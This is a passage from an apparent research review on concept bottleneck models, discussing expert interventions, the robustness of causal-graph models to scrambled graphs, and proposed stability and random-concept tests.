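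A causal graph is easier to edit, since deleting an arrow leaves a valid graph. In the digit experiment, deleting the connection between colour and oddness allowed the model to use the expert's correction. In another test by De Felice and colleagues, a model of biased hiring let "attractive" affect "should be hired" only through "qualified". Fixing the value of "qualified" reduced the effect of attractiveness to exactly zero, while an effect remained in the other designs. This result follows from the graph's structure, so it confirms that the model works as the graph specifies but does not test whether the graph is correct.

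The inspection also covers only the relations between scores. A correct arrow from "digit" to "odd" didn't stop the detectors from reading the colour.

### Stability and random baselines for these models

No published study appears to have applied Raman and colleagues' stability measure to stochastic, energy-based or causal-graph models, or to have replaced these models' concepts with meaningless ones. Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained each model with ten seeds, but they measured the variation in accuracy and other scores, not in the learned covariances.

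De Felice and colleagues come closest to both tests. They repeated the graph construction three times with several language models and instructions, and the number of wrong arrows usually varied little. But graphs with the same number of errors can have different wrong arrows. The amount of data mattered more. Reducing it from 10,000 data points to 100 raised the number of errors from 1 to 6 on Asia and from 7 to 15 on Sachs.

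They also corrupted the graph by reversing, adding or removing randomly chosen arrows. On Asia, accuracy was 71.8% with 5% of the arrows altered and 70.2% with all of them altered. On Sachs, the figures were 65.1% and 65.0%. They present this as robustness to a wrong graph. It also parallels the result with random concepts. If a model is almost as accurate with a scrambled graph, its accuracy is no evidence that the graph is correct.

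This is probably because the embeddings can carry information from the input past the named concepts. When the researchers removed some of Asia's concepts, the causal model still scored 70.8%, while an ordinary linear bottleneck fell to 56.0%. They also prove that the design can approximate any prediction rule, regardless of its graph.

Scrambling should matter more once an expert corrects concepts, because the arrows then determine which other concepts change. One could run a similar control on a stochastic bottleneck by shuffling the concept names on the covariance matrix and comparing the gain per correction with that of the original matrix. A stability test would be simple for the global version, because its entries already have names and can be compared directly between seeds. The test would need a different starting point, because Vandenhirtz and colleagues start the global matrix from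 the covariance of the training data, so two runs could agree even if training had added nothing.
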